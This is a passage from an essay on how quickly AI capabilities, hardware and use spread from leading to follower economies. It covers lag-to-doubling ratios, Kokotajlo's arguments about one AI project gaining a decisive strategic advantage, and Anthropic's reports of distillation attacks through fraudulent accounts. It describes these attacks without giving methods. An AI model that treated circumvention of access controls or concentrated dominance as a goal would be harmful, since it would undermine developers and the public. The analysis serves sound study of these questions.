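It is harder to measure how long followers take to put AI to comparable use. Microsoft tracks 147 economies' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The table shows the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and those for Thailand come from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9.

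| Place | Share using generative AI | Change from previous quarter, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% | – |
| South Korea | 40.6% | +3.5 |
| United States | 33.0% | – |
| Global North, average | 28.8% | – |
| Japan | 24.7% | +2.2 |
| World | 18.8% | +1.0 |
| Global South, average | 16.2% | – |
| Thailand | 13.4% | +1.0 |

The United States ranks 21st on this measure, although American companies develop most of the leading models. The country that invents a technology does not always use it most widely.

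We can convert the shares into rough lags by estimating how long each place would take to reach the current American level. At its latest pace, Japan would need about a year and Thailand about five. If Thailand sped up to South Korea's pace, it would need less than a year and a half. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so one quarter's growth doesn't reliably predict the next five years. The gap between the Global North and the Global South is still widening.

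These shares probably understate the deployment lag for output, because they count people, not how much work AI does for them. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs AI agents all day. Poor countries often had the equipment for earlier technologies for decades but used it far less intensively than rich countries did. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists obstacles that could produce the same result with AI: weak electricity supply, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions.

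Cheaper models remove some of these obstacles. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. The World Bank recommends affordable AI for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs, over building frontier models. Small models can reduce the need for large data centres, but they won't supply missing managers or machines. A year-old capability is nearly as good as a new one if the leading economy takes 16 years to double, but it is several doublings out of date if that economy doubles every few months.

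Because AI doesn't yet have a long record of adoption, Sytsma (2026) uses smartphones as a guide to its deployment in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND that models competition between two blocs of countries. Smartphone adoption took four years to rise from 10% to 50%. Allowing for faster and slower cases, Sytsma assumes that a lead in deployment, measured in doublings, would halve in roughly two to eight years if nothing renewed it.

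The smartphone figure measures how long adoption takes within a population, not how far one country lags behind another. If two countries each take four years to adopt a technology but one starts a year later, it stays one year behind. Four years is a reasonable estimate of the deployment lag only if the follower starts when the leader has nearly finished.

### Hardware

Sytsma also collected build times for the facilities that AI needs. A chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A country that first builds a chip plant and then a data centre for the chips would need about four to twelve years. Most countries can skip the first step by importing chips, and they can start building the data centre before the chips arrive.

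Build time puts a follower behind only if it starts later than the leader or builds more slowly. A follower that starts construction only after seeing the leader succeed is behind by at least the full build time, and by more if it also has to wait for permits, power lines or imported equipment that the leader already has.

The distribution of AI chips gives a more direct estimate. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China, or almost three doublings. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If the American total has grown at the same pace, it was at China's present level a little over two years ago.

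By the same calculation, all other countries together, which have the remaining 18%, are about 18 months behind the United States. Almost any single one of them would be much further behind. These are lags in total computing power, so they overstate how far behind a small economy is relative to its needs. But they measure the gap between countries directly. China's lag in hardware is about two years, several times its lag in capability.

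A country can also rent computing power abroad, as long as the host country allows it. This works for office software and much research, but not for robots, power stations or factory equipment, which have to be where the work is.

In Sytsma's model, when hardware is scarce, the difference between two blocs' use of AI depends on the difference in their hardware, not on how much AI each wants to use. When hardware is plentiful, each bloc can use as much AI as it wants. A follower with spare computers can therefore start using a free AI model almost at once, but the model is of little use without hardware to run it.

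### The ratios

The table divides four lags by three doubling times. The first is how long the US economy takes to double at its recent growth rate. The second is close to the estimates for an economy in which AI and robots do nearly all the work, and the third would require much better machines.

| Lag | Example | Ratio, doubling in 16 years | Ratio, doubling in 12 months | Ratio, doubling in 3 months |
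|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | open-weight models, early 2026 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 months | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 24 months | roughly China's lag in computing power | 0.13 | 2 | 8 |
| 60 months | a slow data centre, or Thailand's use of AI at its current pace | 0.31 | 5 | 20 |

At today's growth rate, the capability lag hardly affects the relative size of economies. If a follower grows along the same path as the leader, only later, a lag of 0.02 to 0.04 doubling times puts the leader 1.5% to 2.6% ahead. Even a 60-month lag puts it only 24% ahead. For industrial technologies, the lag averaged about 1.3 doubling times.

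If the leading economy doubles every year, whether it reaches half of world output depends on the layer. A leader that starts with a quarter of world output needs a lag of about 19 months (1.6 doubling times) under a pure delay, or about 35 months (2.9 doubling times) if followers catch up gradually, assuming that the rest of the world otherwise stands still. Lags of four and seven months are too short in both cases, a 24-month lag is long enough only under a pure delay, and a 60-month lag is long enough in both.

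If the leader doubles every three months, a seven-month lag also takes it past half under a pure delay. At that speed, the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The 10-month lag at the top of the range for private benchmarks gives a ratio of 3.3, which is enough to pass half even with gradual catch-up. The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index gives a ratio of 1.3, which isn't enough under either a pure delay or gradual catch-up.

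The lags at each layer can overlap or add up. If a follower builds its data centres while it waits for the model, it can catch up once the longest lag has passed. If it starts building only once it has the model, a seven-month capability lag and a 24-month hardware lag add up to 31 months. If the leading economy doubles every year, the ratio of lag to doubling time is then 2.6, compared with 2 when the lags overlap.

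The layer that limits output depends on the kind of boom. If growth comes mainly from software that does research or office work on existing computers, followers can benefit soon after they get a good enough model, and the capability lag is the best guide. But the estimates of a one-year doubling time are for a boom in which factories, robots and chips produce more of themselves. Followers then need the machines as well as the model, so the hardware lag (a ratio of about 2 to 5) is more relevant than the capability lag (0.3 to 0.6).

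The table holds today's lags fixed while the doubling time falls, although faster growth might shorten them. Some of its long lags are also hard to reconcile with short doubling times, because slow construction limits the leader too. Suppose each machine makes new machines worth its own cost every year and lasts ten years on average, but new facilities take five years to build in every country. The leader's economy then doubles about every three years, so a 60-month lag gives a ratio of only 1.6. Even if machines cost a tenth as much, the doubling time is about 15 months and the ratio is 4. A ratio of 20 requires the leader to build much faster than its followers can.

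## Does technology spread faster when growth is faster?

Technology probably does spread faster when growth is faster, but we don't know whether the diffusion lag would shrink in proportion to the doubling time. The lag ratio would stay the same if it did, but if the lag shrank less, a delay that barely matters today could determine how much of the world economy the leader ends up with.

The table shows how much depends on whether technology spreads faster when growth is faster. It starts with a lag of 24 months, roughly China's present lag in computing power, and a doubling time of 16 years, which corresponds to the 4.3% annual rate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026. Growth over longer periods has been slower, which would make the starting ratio of lag to doubling time even lower. Each cell gives the lag, then the ratio.

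| How the lag responds to faster growth | Doubling in 16 years | Doubling in 12 months | Doubling in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in proportion to the doubling time | 24 months, 0.13 | 1.5 months, 0.13 | 11 days, 0.13 |
| Shrinks with the square root of the doubling time | 24 months, 0.13 | 6 months, 0.5 | 3 months, 1 |
| Stays the same | 24 months, 0.13 | 24 months, 2 | 24 months, 8 |

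A leader that starts with a quarter of world output can reach half only if the lag is at least 1.6 times the doubling time. For that to happen, the lag must stay close to its present length while the doubling time falls.

### Why first movers gained less each time

In 2008, Hanson gave reasons to expect a modest advantage for whoever starts the next growth mode. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he compared how much of the later population descended from the first group in each transition. Everyone alive now descends from at most a few thousand early humans, and later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones. The first farmers gained less, and the Western Europeans who began industry gained even less. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested three explanations for this decline.

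A doubling time now contains fewer generations than it once did. A lineage displaces others by leaving more descendants, which takes many generations. At 30 years per generation, Hanson's hunting economy took about 7,500 generations to double, the farming economy took 30, and the industrial economy took half a generation. If a head start always lasts the same fraction of a doubling time, each new group of first movers has had fewer generations to displace everyone else.

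Hanson also argued that people have become better at sharing information. Neighbours can copy a useful machine, whereas a useful gene spreads only if its carriers outbreed others. His remaining explanation is that economies have become more interdependent. As trade connects larger areas, a small group has more difficulty displacing its partners, which would explain why Britain gained so little relative to the rest of Western Europe.

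The argument about generations applies to descendants, not output. A head start of one doubling time doubles the leader's output relative to a follower that stands still, whether the doubling takes 900 years or a month. Hanson also acknowledged that this explanation is sensitive to generation time. If a program can copy itself in an hour, about 700 generations fit into a one-month doubling time, far more than in the farming era.

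Better sharing and wider trade are stronger reasons to expect a short lag, but neither implies that the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Hanson only supposed that the lag might be a fixed fraction of the doubling time, and gave no evidence for it. One commenter also doubted that AI would be as easy to share as farming and industry were, because rivals could copy farms and factories by studying them but would find it very hard to reverse-engineer a program that stays on its owner's server.

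### A short lead in a fast race

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued the opposite in a 2019 post for AI Impacts. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that in the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

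This is the same reasoning as in the lag ratio. Thirty years is between one and two doublings for an economy that doubles every 15 to 35 years, and so is three years if the economy grows ten times as fast. The 30-year threshold is less convincing. One critic replied that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Kokotajlo also took the figure from great powers, and a company that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources would need a much longer lead.

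Kokotajlo also had to explain how anyone could stay 0.3 to 3 years ahead. He expected leaks and successful spying to increase only slightly, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build one. England failed to keep its industrial methods secret, but Kokotajlo thought secrets leak much more from an entire economy than from an AI project. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

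### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they need a year to reach where the company is now. If the rivals instead gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put the company only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead. The lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, even if nobody leaks anything.

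He illustrated the mistake with a toy model. Several projects discover ideas, and each project decides whether to publish an idea or hoard it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones.

If all projects keep their ideas to themselves, they behave like two identical cars that accelerate along the same slip road three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, that research helps both projects equally, like a strong wind that provides 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second just as hard. The gap in metres then grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

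Suppose the leader starts with 2,000 ideas, the follower starts with 1,000, and the leader's total doubles every year. Both can use all new public ideas, and each makes private discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has. The leader's lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current total.

| Public share of the leader's new ideas | Lead in ideas at the start | Lead in ideas after 5 years | Lead in time at the start | Lead in time after 5 years |
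|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 32,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 1,000 | 5,700 | 9 months | 7 weeks |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,400 | 7 months | 12 days |

Only private discoveries add to the lead in ideas. If a share p of discoveries is public, the lead grows by a factor of 2^(1 − p) each time the leader's total stock of ideas doubles, so it shrinks relative to that total by a factor of 2^p. If 90% of discoveries are public, the leader has 40% more private ideas after five years than at the start, but they make up only about 2% of its total.

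The table measures the lead as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. At the start of the 90% case, the backward-looking gap is 12 months, but the follower needs only 7 months to reach the leader's current total. Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models measure the backward-looking gap, so they could overstate how long a follower will need when most progress is public.

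With no sharing, the follower repeats the leader's path a year later. The ratio of lag to doubling time stays at one in the table only because growth is steady. If the leader instead doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third, the follower is still a year behind, but the ratio rises from one to three, in proportion to the leader's growth rate.

The model gives Hanson's fixed fraction if we change it slightly so that the follower uses public ideas but discovers nothing itself. The follower's total settles at the public share, p, of the leader's, and its lag settles at log2(1/p) doubling times. With 90% sharing, the lag is 0.15 doubling times, or about eight weeks if the leader's total doubles every year and under five days if it doubles every month. The ratio of lag to doubling time stays constant however fast growth becomes, provided the public share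 also stays constant.

That condition could easily fail. If AI systems inside one company begin to do most of its research, much less of its progress will come from public sources. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the follower discovers nothing, a 30% private share puts the leader 43% ahead, or about half a doubling. That lead alone seems too small for domination, unless the private ideas are much more important than the public ones.

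### Leaks, money and institutions

A commenter on Kokotajlo's retraction suggested that technology might speed up much more than the social processes that spread it. A spy may still need years to gain an organisation's trust. Suppose a rival steals everything the leader knows once every two years and learns nothing in between. If the leader's knowledge doubles every 16 years, the leader is never more than 9% ahead. If it doubles every six months, the leader knows 16 times as much as the rival just before each theft.

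Kokotajlo agreed that this could make domination more likely than in earlier transitions, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in calendar time. Slow spying helps the leader keep its own discoveries, but followers can still benefit from public research without stealing anything.

Financial pressure to share technology may increase with growth. In 2019, Kokotajlo pointed out that the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and still had a parent company willing to pay. Christiano replied that a company that refuses to sell its technology gives up money it could spend on developing more. That lost income matters more in a boom, because if the economy doubles every year, an investor whose wealth stays constant has an eighth of their former share of the world's wealth after three years and can buy a correspondingly smaller share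 of its computing power.

A company can reduce this cost by selling access to an AI system without revealing how it works. A government can avoid it by taxing the booming economy to fund a secret project. Selling access would keep the capability lag long for anyone trying to build the same system, but it could shorten the deployment lag for customers, including those in follower countries.

If catch-up did not speed up during a boom, followers would end up very far behind. In one of Sytsma's examples, a technology gap would halve every five years if nothing else affected it. If the leader adds 2% a year to its relative advantage, the gap settles at about 15%. If the leader instead adds enough to double its relative advantage every year, the gap settles at about 150 to one. To keep the gap at 15% in the second case, the halving time would have to fall from five years to less than eight weeks.

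Sytsma notes that catch-up might also strengthen as the gap widens, because followers have more to copy. In his model, this can keep a gap that would otherwise grow forever finite, though very large. Stronger catch-up would help followers during a boom, but only after they had fallen far behind.

### What two or three transitions can show

At first sight, history fits Hanson's fixed fraction well. Measured by world growth, the ratio of lag to doubling time was 3.3 for farming and 3.0 for industry. It changed little because the doubling time fell about 60-fold between the two eras and the lag fell about 67-fold.

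The match depends on the choice of data. The ratio for industry is only 1.3 if we use income per person in the leading economies, and the ratio for farming could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 6.7. The ratio could therefore have fallen by four-fifths, stayed the same or almost doubled between the farming and industrial eras. But the lag is unlikely to have stayed anywhere near constant, since a 3,000-year lag in the industrial era would have meant a ratio of 86 or more.

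But the lag may have fallen for reasons other than faster growth. Steamships, railways and telegraphs made it easier to move goods and information, which would have shortened lags even in a slow-growing economy. Lags also kept falling during the industrial era, when growth changed much less. The typical lag between Western countries and others was about a tenth as long for technologies invented in 1970 as for those invented in 1820. The growth rate of the leading economies may have doubled over that period, but if the ratio of lag to doubling time were fixed, that would only have cut the lag by about half.

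The technologies also spread in different ways. Farming crossed Europe mainly because farmers moved and had children, whereas countries could buy industrial machines or learn to build them. A ratio near 3 in both cases could easily be a coincidence.

The appearance of humans might count as a third transition, but it has no comparable lag. Other human-like species died out rather than taking up the new way of living a few doublings later, and only some of their genes survive in people alive today. This case counts against any general rule that followers catch up after a fixed number of doublings, although modern economies can copy each other in ways that separate species couldn't.

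Applying a pattern from two cases to AI would also be a large extrapolation. If the lag were 1.3 doubling times, followers would be 16 months behind an economy that doubles every year, which is similar to lags we already see for some technologies. They would be about 40 days behind an economy that doubles every month, and many governments take longer than that to approve a building.

### Products that improve quickly

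*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) compared how fast 18 products spread in the United States with how fast their core technologies improved. Dishwashers, which depend on electric motors, took 50 years to reach a tenth of American households, and those motors improved by about 3% a year. DVD players took three years to reach the same share, and their core technology, optical storage, improved by 27% a year.

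After controlling for price and type of buyer, if one technology's annual rate of improvement was 20 percentage points higher than another's, it spread about 50% faster until it reached 10% of its market. The average rate of improvement was about 21% a year, so roughly doubling it went with spreading about 1.5 times as fast. The relationship was weaker after that point, and it was no longer statistically significant for the rise from 30% to 50% of the market.

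This suggests that the lag shrinks when technology improves faster, but less than proportionally. It is only indirect evidence, because all the data come from one country and a product's rate of improvement is not the growth rate of an economy. DVD players also differ from dishwashers in many other ways, such as needing no plumbing.

Faster progress can speed up adoption by changing which skills are worth learning. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) models an economy where each technology requires its own skills. People keep using older technologies because they have already learned them, so a new technology takes time to reach peak use. When technology advances faster in the model, skilled workers shift towards newer technologies, which then spread sooner.

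Faster growth can also make people wait to adopt a technology. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983) that firms decide when to adopt a technology partly by guessing how it will improve. A firm that expects rapid innovation may worry that the equipment it buys now will soon be obsolete, as David explains in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

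Whether waiting makes sense depends on how quickly the equipment pays for itself. A buyer has good reason to wait if a robot takes two years to earn back its price and a much better one will arrive in six months, but if the robot pays for itself in six weeks, waiting is expensive even when better robots are coming. An economy of self-reproducing machines can double quickly only if the machines pay for themselves quickly, so fear of obsolescence would probably delay followers less in such a boom than in an ordinary period of rapid invention.

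### Steps that AI could speed up

AI could shorten some parts of the lag directly by helping followers reverse-engineer products, rewrite old software and train staff. One commenter on Kokotajlo's original post doubted that a slower team could learn within three months to use stolen code as well as its creators. Another replied that automated testing might speed up that learning too.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview with the head of Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that people blame slow diffusion for what are really shortcomings of the models. He argued that a capable AI should be easier to take on than a human employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with its copies, and because an employer can copy one that already works well.

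Amodei replied that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, but "not infinitely fast". Individual programmers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months before large companies do. A large company has to get legal approval, check security, justify the cost and explain the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers. He said some large companies shorten their usual purchasing process because the tool is so useful. This is evidence that a more valuable technology can lead institutions to adopt it faster, although Amodei is describing his own company's product.

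Amodei was unsure how soon very capable AI would bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He suggested one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Medicines take even longer, because they must be made, approved and distributed. He noted that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to distribute, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine was invented.

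Even a small step that doesn't speed up can come to make up most of the lag. Suppose a follower is 24 months behind, with 18 months of work that speeds up as much as the economy and 6 months of legal approval that doesn't speed up at all. If the doubling time falls from 16 years to one year, the work takes about five weeks and the total lag is seven months, so the ratio of the lag to the doubling time is 0.6. If the doubling time falls to three months, the work takes about eight days, but the lag is still more than six months and the ratio is 2.1. Under a pure delay, the legal approval, which was only a quarter of the original lag, is then enough to take a leader that starts with a quarter of world output past half.

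Slow construction, unlike slow legal approval, also limits the leader. If the leader's economy doubles every three months, someone has probably found a quicker way to build, and followers could build faster too if they can buy the machines or copy the methods.

Laws and trust have no such physical link to the leader's growth. One country might let robots build power stations without waiting for individual permits while its neighbour requires two years of hearings. The first country's boom would not by itself shorten those hearings, but the neighbour would lose much more income by waiting, which would give its government a strong reason to change the rules.

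## Does copyable software keep the lag short?

Easy copying helps keep followers within months of the leader in AI capability. It shortens the lag in output much less, because followers also need chips, power stations and factories. Copying might get harder once AI systems do most of the leader's research.

The lag might be very short because a trained AI model is just a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in a little over two hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original. Farms and factories could not be sent abroad this way. Farming took about 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe, and a country that wanted steamships had to buy or build every one. If new AI capabilities reached other countries within a day, and those countries needed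 nothing else, the lag ratio would be only 0.03 even if the leading economy doubled every month, and the leader would be about 2% ahead.

Companies rarely hand over the files of their best models, however, so followers usually have to reproduce a capability themselves.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. It included a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to answer a question, so rivals knew that the approach worked.

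DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. According to State of AI, DeepSeek's paper reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, against 79.2% for o1, the preview's successor. R1 was also slightly ahead on a second mathematics test and a programming test. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

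Independent tests suggest a longer lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran the main benchmarks of the period themselves and combined the results into a score out of 100. R1 scored 12 points below OpenAI's model. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

Cloutier and colleagues then made the same comparison for models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. Both lags were shorter than the eight and a half months DeepSeek took to catch up with o1. But the leading companies were also releasing models more often, every 51 days on average instead of every 120. DeepSeek's lag covered about two releases, while the later lags covered about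 three and three and a half. Releases differ in how much progress they represent, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that copying has sped up more than progress at the frontier has.

### Methods, people and files

An outside team can sometimes reproduce a result from a few published details. In 2020, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and described its design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reports that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The full account of AlphaFold 2 came out the same day as the academics' paper, too late to help them.

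Open-weight release is faster, and it helps leaders as well as followers. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But followers can't count on open releases, because developers can stop releasing weights. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of keeping more of their best models closed, while Baidu moved toward open release after seeing R1's success.

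Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, as when staff moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but they move towards the leaders too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So it is unclear whether staff moves help followers catch up.

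A thief who stole an AI model's weights would have the whole capability immediately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a theft of more ordinary software, in which hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. The theft saved them much of the design work, but they would still need a factory to build the drones.

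The simplest way to spread a model abroad is to sell access to it, since customers there can use it at once. Refusing to sell doesn't always prevent this. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China, but it reports that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

### How much distillation helps

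Distillation lets a follower train its own model on a stronger model's answers. The follower needs access to the stronger model, but not to its weights.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was still collecting exchanges when Anthropic released a new model, and it switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges, between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who says the accusations are meant to hold back China's development and that the whole industry uses distillation.

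Nobody outside these companies knows how much the answers helped. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from Claude. He thinks this is enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, but doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies' progress. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference.

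In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by "several times" but doesn't close it. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an American open-weight model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much distillation helped. Distillation also works less well when the new model is much smaller than the original. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

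Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, but distillation lets it manage with a fifth of what it would otherwise need. The tenfold gap then matters only as much as a twofold one. If the leader's computing power doubles every nine months, the follower would be nine months behind, compared with about 30 months without distillation.

American security agencies think distillation matters more than Lambert does. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe it as the core of Chinese companies' strategy and report that it significantly shortens development. But their account of R1 is hard to follow, because most of the dozen American models that they say DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and an earlier model, V3, came out after R1's first release in January 2025. Those later models, which include GPT-5, can't have contributed to the original R1, although a few appeared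 early enough to help with the May update. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also told the US Congress that DeepSeek used unauthorised distillation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives the strongest reason to think followers could manage without distillation. Distilled answers mostly give a model a good starting point. The largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any examples of reasoning to imitate. The approach was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. If American companies cut off access to their models, Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, which would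 be slower and more expensive.

This may understate the benefit, because a stronger model can also help during reinforcement learning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, points out that a follower can use the stronger model to grade attempts at tasks that are hard to check, such as rewriting a large program in another language. To measure the full effect, someone would have to train the same large model twice, once with distilled data and once without. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies keep private.

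Trends in capability can't settle the question either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, shows the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 came out, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that these figures can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering. Epoch AI's guess is therefore probably the best available.

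Distillation also involves a delay, because a follower can't start until it has access to the leader's model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. If the leading economy doubles every three months, it would double once in that time.

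### What a follower still needs

A follower that could copy every new model on the day the leader finished it would still need chips to run the copies. China has about a seventh of the computing power of the United States, so it could run only about a seventh as many copies.

A follower also can't learn from the weights how to make the next model. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. For reinforcement learning, a follower has to generate attempts with its own model, which Interconnects estimates takes more than half of the computing power. It also has to build varied practice problems and reliable ways to check the answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* identifies this engineering, rather than a lack of examples to imitate, as the usual bottleneck.

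A leader with more chips can also run more copies of its best model to do research. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is small today but could grow within a few years. If so, a company with ten times as many AI researchers could pull ahead of a rival that has the same model.

Factories and power stations are harder still to copy. People might learn from a model how to design a chip-making machine, but someone has to build it, and the companies that can are spread across several countries. Davidson notes that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output, at least at first. The leader therefore needs other countries too, which could help the boom spread.

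### AI in German factories

Davidson expects the sellers of AI to take production abroad. If American companies developed AI that could do nearly all office and research work, they would have plenty of engineers and managers in the form of software, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials would be in other countries. The AI would be worth most where it could direct the use of all three.

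In his example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use their existing factories and machines to build robots. Each generation of robots then helps build the next one there. If this happened everywhere, most of the new industry would be outside the United States from the start. If AI raised output by the same proportion in every country, the American share of world output would stay at about a quarter however fast the world economy grew.

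The companies would have a strong incentive to sell, because refusing would cost them revenue and might send customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson thinks only a large, coordinated government effort could stop the technology from spreading this way. He is less sure who would get the gains. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of them, but if several companies competed, the price would fall and the owners of the German factories might keep most of the gains.

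The form of payment also affects which country's output appears to grow. Suppose a German factory makes robots worth $100 million, ignoring the cost of materials:

- If it pays an American company $60 million for AI services, those services count towards American GDP and only $40 million counts towards Germany's.
- If competition cuts the fee to $10 million, $90 million counts towards German GDP.
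- If the American company buys the factory and takes its return as profit instead of fees, the whole $100 million counts towards German GDP, but the profit belongs to Americans.

Germany could tax the profit in the last case, but its people might still own little of the new industry. European colonists built mines and railways across Africa and India, and much of the income went abroad. Davidson raises the possibility that American companies would use their early profits to buy most of the world's factories and machines. The boom could then reach many countries while American companies owned most of it.

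Owners of scarce equipment would have more bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for the most advanced chips, and even a very capable AI company could need many months to replace it. If the AI company leads its rivals by only a few months, ASML can wait and deal with the next one to catch up. An ordinary factory can't do this because the AI company can go to one of the factory's many competitors.

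Davidson's argument is strongest at the beginning of a boom, when existing factories and workers are valuable. If robots could soon build better factories from scratch, the leader could put those factories at home, and Germany's starting advantage would matter less. Germany's share would then depend on how many robots it had already built and whether it was free to use them to make more.

### Projects that don't share

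Yudkowsky argued that countries are a poor guide to how knowledge would spread between AI projects. In his view, discoveries soon cross borders, so the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, even if knowledge helps to create more knowledge. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out.

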